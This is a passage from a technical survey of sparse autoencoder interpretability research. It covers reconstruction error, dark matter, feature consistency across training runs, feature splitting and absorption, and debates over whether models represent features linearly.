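The new baseline is a random mixture of feature directions. The researchers confirmed the gap that Gurnee found against isotropic noise, but most of it disappeared against the new baseline. The results varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions and random mixtures did almost the same damage.

So Gurnee's measurements are still valid, but they no longer show that SAE errors are pathological. This is only mildly good news for SAEs, because the gap closed only because the new baseline is more harmful, and the reconstructions damage the model exactly as much as before. An error that acts like a random mixture of features still alters features the model uses. Gurnee's warning about distance as a training target also still applies, since two errors of the same length can have very different effects.

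The same baseline had made some evidence for SAEs look too strong. Anthropic had reported that pushing an activation along a latent's direction changes the output more than pushing it in a random direction, which suggested that latents are "levers" the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim found that this also held against isotropic noise. Compared with random mixtures, however, the latents' directions had larger or smaller effects depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity, with larger effects in SAEs that had fewer active latents.

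### Two kinds of dark matter

In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic, Chris Olah suggested that SAEs might be unable to find most features. Olah described an SAE with 13 million latents, trained on Anthropic's model Claude, that had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. If each place has its own feature, there should be at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, each correspondingly rarer in the training text.

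Olah called these rare features the "dark matter" of neural networks and compared SAEs to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. Better methods would reveal rarer features, but those below some frequency might stay hidden unless someone found a far more efficient way to learn them. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a model has a separate feature for each thing it knows about. A model might instead represent a particular coffee shop as a combination of more common features.

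Three months later, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used the term differently in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, to mean the variance in activations that an SAE leaves unexplained. A feature that is active on one token in a billion contributes almost nothing to this variance, so an SAE could miss nearly all of Olah's dark matter and still leave very little variance unexplained. They were concerned because researchers at OpenAI had found that reconstruction error seemed to level off above zero as SAEs grew, which suggested that some error would remain however large the SAE was.

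Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error they could predict from the activation itself. They used publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 long passages of text. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. Write the error as e(x) = x − x̂. The first regression predicts its squared length from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the second predicts the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix B:

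‖e(x)‖² ≈ a · x

e(x) ≈ Bx

The first regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, with the weakest fits in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the model's loss on it, did much worse in most layers. The second regression explained between 15% and 72%, and less for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Its predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. The similarity would have been near 1 if the regression were only correcting for reconstructions that were too short.

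It makes sense that missing features would leave an error of this kind. Suppose an SAE captures everything in an activation except one feature, with strength f and direction v, where v has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the other features. The error is then fv. The strength f equals v · x, so the error is (v · x)v, which is a linear function of x. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error in two:

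linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e(x) − Bx

They expected the linear part of the error to contain most of the features that a larger SAE could still learn. Results from the middle layers of the two Gemma models fitted this, since the linear error shrank as SAEs became wider at a fixed sparsity, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If this trend continues at greater widths, adding latents will never remove the nonlinear error, although allowing more latents to be active at once does reduce it. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

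The researchers also tested whether linear and nonlinear error differ in kind. They picked an SAE whose two errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on linear error, and an automated test rated its latents about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error were simply a sum of features waiting to be learned, the SAE trained on it might have been expected to explain more of the variance.

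The nonlinear error affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. An SAE's encoder selects latents in a single step and may select a poor combination. To try to reduce the nonlinear error, they kept the decoder's directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for the best combination of the same number of latents. This cut the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor selection among the existing directions is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

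SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream, and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it, did slightly better, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Some of what a circuit's error node contains could therefore come from upstream latents, but most of it remains unexplained.

Olah's argument and this one therefore suggest different remedies. Larger or more efficient SAEs could capture features that are merely rare. A nonlinear error that persists at every width would need a different way of modeling activations, and Engels and colleagues suggested looking at penalties other than sparsity.

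### Good scores from random networks

Even an SAE with a small reconstruction error may not have found anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, by fitting SAEs to trained and randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For one randomized version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third had the model's initial weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

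A Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 100 latents from each SAE, then used its explanations to judge whether marked tokens had activated those latents. Trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings, especially in larger models, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction showed much the same pattern. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random networks with one layer.

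A random network can score well because it still carries information about its input. Each word has a consistent embedding, and random layers scramble it consistently, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires only on "papers" or "trainers". Such a latent is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is low if the latent fires on only one or a few. Entropy stayed low in random models but rose from layer to layer in trained ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. Some latents in the trained Pythia-6.9B also fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, a combination missing from the random versions.

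The researchers claimed only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find anything in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. They used one family of models and one dataset. Their entropy measure is evidence in favour of SAEs, since it picks up a difference between trained and random models that the standard scores miss.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines that fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. The baselines scored close to the fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The paper also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, where they explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. SAEs may do better on real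 activations.

### The same data, different latents

No one has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers have looked for indirect signs that SAEs find them. One sign is whether SAEs trained from different random weights learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the runs shared just 30% of their latents.

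SAEs may disagree partly because their training stops too early. Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, followed SAEs through training on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. For each latent's direction in one SAE, Liu found the most similar direction in another and averaged these similarities. Even unrelated SAEs score above zero, because the best of many random matches will have some similarity, so Liu compared every score with that of random directions. Reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, when agreement between SAEs was still no better than random. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 further passes and settled at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. In one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training.

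Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. When Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, as is common in SAE training, the agreement score jumped to 0.888 by the tenth pass but later fell below its level without resetting. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that, with longer training, the directions of two SAEs become similar sooner than the inputs on which their latents fire. Two SAEs with similar directions can therefore still represent a particular sentence differently.

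Better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better agreement between runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several designs on Pythia-160M with about 32 active latents. The design with the best reconstruction explained 96% of the variance but had the lowest score on one measure of agreement, 0.51. A plain ReLU SAE explained the least variance, 84%, and had the highest score, 0.82. On a second measure of agreement, the design with the best reconstruction did about as well as most of the others, so its low score on the first may partly reflect its many duplicate latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argued that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure alongside reconstruction.

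*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the problem and the most favourable to SAEs. The researchers trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent there. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the 30% in Llama, but the GPT-2 SAEs were smaller, and the models, layers and matching rules differed.

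Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing a set of them hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. The researchers chose that ratio to account for stable latents firing more often.

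Together, the unstable latents occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. Similarly, any two crossing axes on a sheet of paper can describe every point on it, but nothing about the sheet favours one pair. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same result with artificial data, where SAEs found the right region but not the true features inside it. A reproducible region is therefore information about the model, but it isn't enough to identify which directions within it, if any, the model treats as separate variables.

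## Feature splitting, absorption and the dispute over the model's real variables

The latents an SAE learns depend on its size as well as its random seed. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

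Lewis Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) describes a case in which splitting obscures a model's variables instead of showing them in more detail. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with one variable for colour (red, blue or green) and another for shape (circle, square or triangle). Six latents are enough, with two active for each object. But a larger SAE may learn nine latents, one for each combination, because each object then needs only one active latent. The nine latents are sparser, but they hide what blue squares and blue circles have in common. An SAE of unlimited width could even learn a latent for every data point. Smith compared this to Funes, a character in a Borges story who gives every number its own name and doesn't understand that this is the opposite of a number system.

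### Comparing SAEs of different sizes

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (July 2024), Bussmann and Leask tested what a larger SAE adds to a smaller one. They took two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents, and copied latents one at a time from the larger SAE into the smaller. A copied latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the information is then added twice.

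The larger SAE captured both new information and finer detail. It had 657 latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller one, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less, and 628 of them improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added. One fired on "make sure", for which the smaller SAE had nothing closer than a latent for words like "suggest" and "note". Of the 879 latents that resembled an existing one, 598 made the reconstruction worse when added. The researchers could still swap these in by removing their counterparts, which usually reduced the number of active latents. The cut-off of 0.7 was somewhat arbitrary, and the other 281 similar latents also improved the reconstruction, so the test does not cleanly separate new information from finer detail.

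Small SAEs therefore miss some features. To test whether large SAEs combine separate features into single latents, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and the original SAE had 49,152 latents. It reconstructed each latent's direction from about four meta-latents on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

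Leask and colleagues called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones). They concluded that no SAE size provides such a set, and advised researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

Their evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The model might have a single variable for Einstein, whose direction lies close to "science" because the two have similar uses, even though a person can describe him as a famous German scientist. The team's first post about meta-SAEs, in August 2024, reported some causal evidence from an informal test on three cities. By changing selected meta-latents, the team could make GPT-2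 favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while still placing the city in Japan.

### Why a general latent goes silent

Feature splitting tends to leave latents that a person can recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent that fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on words starting with an uppercase "L", which can be combined to detect both. They also identified a more troublesome pattern, feature absorption, in which a general latent seems to work but fails to fire on some cases it should cover.

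The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. "Short" starts with S, so v never appears without u, and the activation for "short" is u + v. If the autoencoder has a separate latent for each direction, both fire at strength 1 on "short", and the total activation is 2.

A single latent pointing along u + v can do the same job. SAEs usually keep every decoder direction at length 1, since they could otherwise reduce the penalty for nothing by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. The vector u + v has length √2, so the latent's direction is (u + v)/√2, and it must fire at √2 ≈ 1.41:

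√2 · (u + v)/√2 = u + v

The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, provided that the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". An encoder direction of u − v makes this possible. On another S-word, where only u is present, the latent's input is (u − v) · u = 1, so it fires. On "short", the input is (u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Chanin and colleagues proved that training can slide into this solution gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent reads u − δv and writes u, while the child latent reads v and writes v + δu. On "short", the parent fires at 1 − δ and the child at 1, which gives

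(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so more absorption always lowers the penalty. The total falls to 1 at δ = 1 because the proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. With the length fixed, the total is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily as δ rises, but only to about 1.41.

They confirmed the effect in a small simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. When the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing how strongly they fire also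 absorb features, because omitting one latent lets them use another to reconstruct something else.

### Testing real SAEs on first letters

Chanin and colleagues chose a language-model task with definite answers, naming the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. They then searched all the residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that Google DeepMind had released for the model, and found the latent in each SAE that best matched each probe.

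The probes did better than the latents of every SAE. In SAEs with few active latents, a first-letter latent was usually right when it fired but missed many words that began with its letter, while in SAEs with many active latents, such a latent caught most of those words but also fired on words that began with other letters.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from it, ablating it no longer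 had a significant effect, so the model was relying on the "starts with S" component that the "short" latent had absorbed.

To measure how common this is, they first collected all the latents that had split a letter between them, adding latents to a small probe as long as each one clearly improved it. Next they looked for words that the full probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

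absorption rate = cases of absorption / words the full probe classifies correctly

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents. Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs of two designs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by later layers attention has moved the letter information to the position where the model answers.

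Adjusting the width or sparsity does not solve the problem. A narrower SAE absorbs less but lacks the new information that the stitching experiments found in wider ones. Allowing more active latents makes the first-letter latents fire on wrong words, and the best setting differs by letter. The sparsest SAEs did best for rare letters such as Z, while other letters needed 30 to 50 active latents. The underlying problem is that training rewards absorption whenever a specific feature always occurs with a general one.

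Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to detect deception might not fire on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent. The usual check, reading texts on which the latent fires, can reveal false positives but not misses. To look for misses, Anthropic had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to four concepts, and compared the ratings with the activity of the corresponding latents. The latents did not match their labels closely, and sometimes several latents seemed to cover a topic together. Absorption also complicates circuits, which may need a separate latent for every exception. First letters may be an unusually bad case, though, because a word completely determines its first letter, and few instances of deception fit into such a strict hierarchy.

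### Remedies for absorption

The best-known remedy is the *Matryoshka* SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and learns several reconstructions at once, the first from a small group of latents and each later one from a larger group that includes the previous group. The first group has to reconstruct the activation for "short" without the later latents, so that reconstruction would be worse if its "starts with S" latent didn't fire. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reported much less absorption than in ordinary SAEs when both had 40 active latents, and fewer combined latents like "blue square". The reconstruction was slightly worse.

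*C²R*, presented by Jin, Wang and colleagues at ICML in 2026, attributed absorption to SAEs minimising their sparsity penalty one example at a time. Its method adds a penalty when latents with similar directions are active within the same batch of examples, which pushes the SAE to use one latent per concept. On Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, this reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. However, latents for related concepts, such as Monday and Tuesday, may also have similar directions, so the penalty could make an SAE less likely to keep them separate.

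### Does every feature have its own direction?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent features as directions in activation space. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak version, in which some features are directions, from a strong one, in which all of them are. Smith saw considerable evidence for the weak version. But finding many such directions doesn't establish the strong version, because a model could also have features that aren't directions.

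A separate assumption is that a person can understand what each direction means in isolation. Smith's counterexample was a loop counter, the variable that records how many times a program's loop has run. The program depends on it, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, the texts that activated it would probably look unrelated, and researchers who score latents by how well their activating texts explain them would count it as a failure.

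Smith argued against the strong hypothesis itself using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it knows something that it doesn't store as a separate item. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a search through many continuations favoured it. The program must represent the choice somewhere, but it may have no variable for the reason. Similarly, a model could use a collection of circuits and rules of thumb to follow the rule for how a knight moves, without having a feature for the rule. This is another reason to doubt Olah's "dark matter" argument, since a model's knowledge of rare things might be tacit too. Smith meant the chess example only to prove that tacit computation is possible, and didn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model. It is an open question how much tacit computation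 language models do, and Smith agreed in the comments that the linear hypothesis is hard to test on its own.

Jake Mendel, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (June 2024), had argued that even perfect SAEs would miss information carried by the arrangement of feature directions. Mendel imagined an SAE that rebuilt every activation exactly from 100 million clearly labelled latents. According to the superposition hypothesis, the latents' directions matter little as long as they are nearly perpendicular or, in a more careful version, reflect which features occur together. If so, someone could build an equivalent set of activations from the labels by choosing suitable directions at random. Mendel thought the model would be less able to use this copy because it would lack the information in the original arrangement.

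The clearest evidence came from another 2024 paper by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that language models place the days of the week on a circle, in order. If day k sits at an angle of 360k/7 degrees, a model could find the day three days later by rotating the vector by about 154 degrees. A list of seven separate latents, one for each day, would not show this structure. Feature splitting is further evidence, since the latents that replace a general one tend to lie close together. Bussmann and Leask found that the weekday latent in their smallest SAE lay near the average of the single-day latents in a much larger one. Mendel suspected that such structure is common and that researchers had noticed the circle because it is easy to draw.

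Olah replied that a circle can still be linear. In his view, a representation is linear if the vectors for different features add up and a feature becomes stronger as its vector gets longer. A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions, since the angle gives the day, the length gives the intensity, and the vector can be added to those of other features. Olah thought that most interpretability methods would need little change to handle such multidimensional features, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues later changed their paper's title from "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" to "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear".

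Olah's reply preserves the claim that the representation is linear, but makes it harder to regard latents as the model's units. Every point on a circle defines its own direction, so there are infinitely many candidate units and, as Olah noted, none is privileged. An SAE has to divide the circle into pieces, and the number of pieces will depend on the SAE's size. Most of Mendel's objection also still stands, because he asked what a list of directions fails to explain, and that problem remains whether or not the representation is linear.

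### Variables of the data or of the model

In January 2025, a forum post from Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argued more generally that methods studying one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which describe patterns in the data, instead of "features of the model", which the model's computations use.

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in its training data, but it treats them as unrelated. The curve will be visible in the activations, and an SAE may learn latents for pieces of it, although the model doesn't use the curve. Similarly, in the coloured shapes example, "blue square" is the wrong unit if later layers read colour and shape separately, but the activations of that one layer don't show how later layers read them.

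In a third example, an MLP layer uses ten neurons to approximate x². Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) for some a and b, and the output weights combine the ten results into one number. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations matters to the rest of the model. The other nine are by-products of the approximation, and an SAE trained on the activations can't distinguish that direction from the others. In a real layer, thousands of such computations might overlap. The by-products could look interpretable, since each would tend to be active when the model performs a particular task.

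The post recommended giving the methods more information about how the model uses its activations. Transcoders do this to some extent because they learn a layer's output from its input, and Apollo Research was trying to break down a model's weights directly. But the post expressed doubt that any existing method could handle all of its examples.

One commenter thought that finding the right concepts but dividing them up wrongly was a minor problem. The commenter argued that a researcher with latents for "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects on later layers to get the effect of "red". The commenter added that the model has its own language anyway, which researchers have to translate into ours. One of the post's authors answered that the same argument would defend using neurons, since they represent the activations perfectly and every feature is some combination of them, but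 that the task is to find the right combination. The commenter replied that a person can still understand from a "red square" latent what the model is representing, but not from a list of neuron activations.

The commenter's point seems right for learning which concepts a model represents, but less convincing for circuits. Adding up two latents is easy, but after absorption, someone tracing "starts with S" might have to add up a separate latent for every word that the general latent misses.

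Another commenter suggested testing each finding instead of abandoning the approach. Researchers can change a supposed feature and see whether the model's output changes as expected, or repeat the analysis after scrambling the data or the model's weights, as in the experiments with random transformers. These checks could show that a pattern comes only from the data, but they wouldn't identify the correct variables. Those defending the post accepted that they had no conclusive argument, which was why its title said "may be".

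Smith's conclusion about SAEs was also milder than the essay's title suggests. The weak hypothesis is enough to make SAEs useful for finding examples of what a model represents, including worrying ones, and Smith regarded the progress so far as real. But Smith doubted enumerative safety, a plan in which researchers list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. That plan needs the strong hypothesis, because a model could act on a goal that it represents only tacitly and that would therefore never appear on the list.
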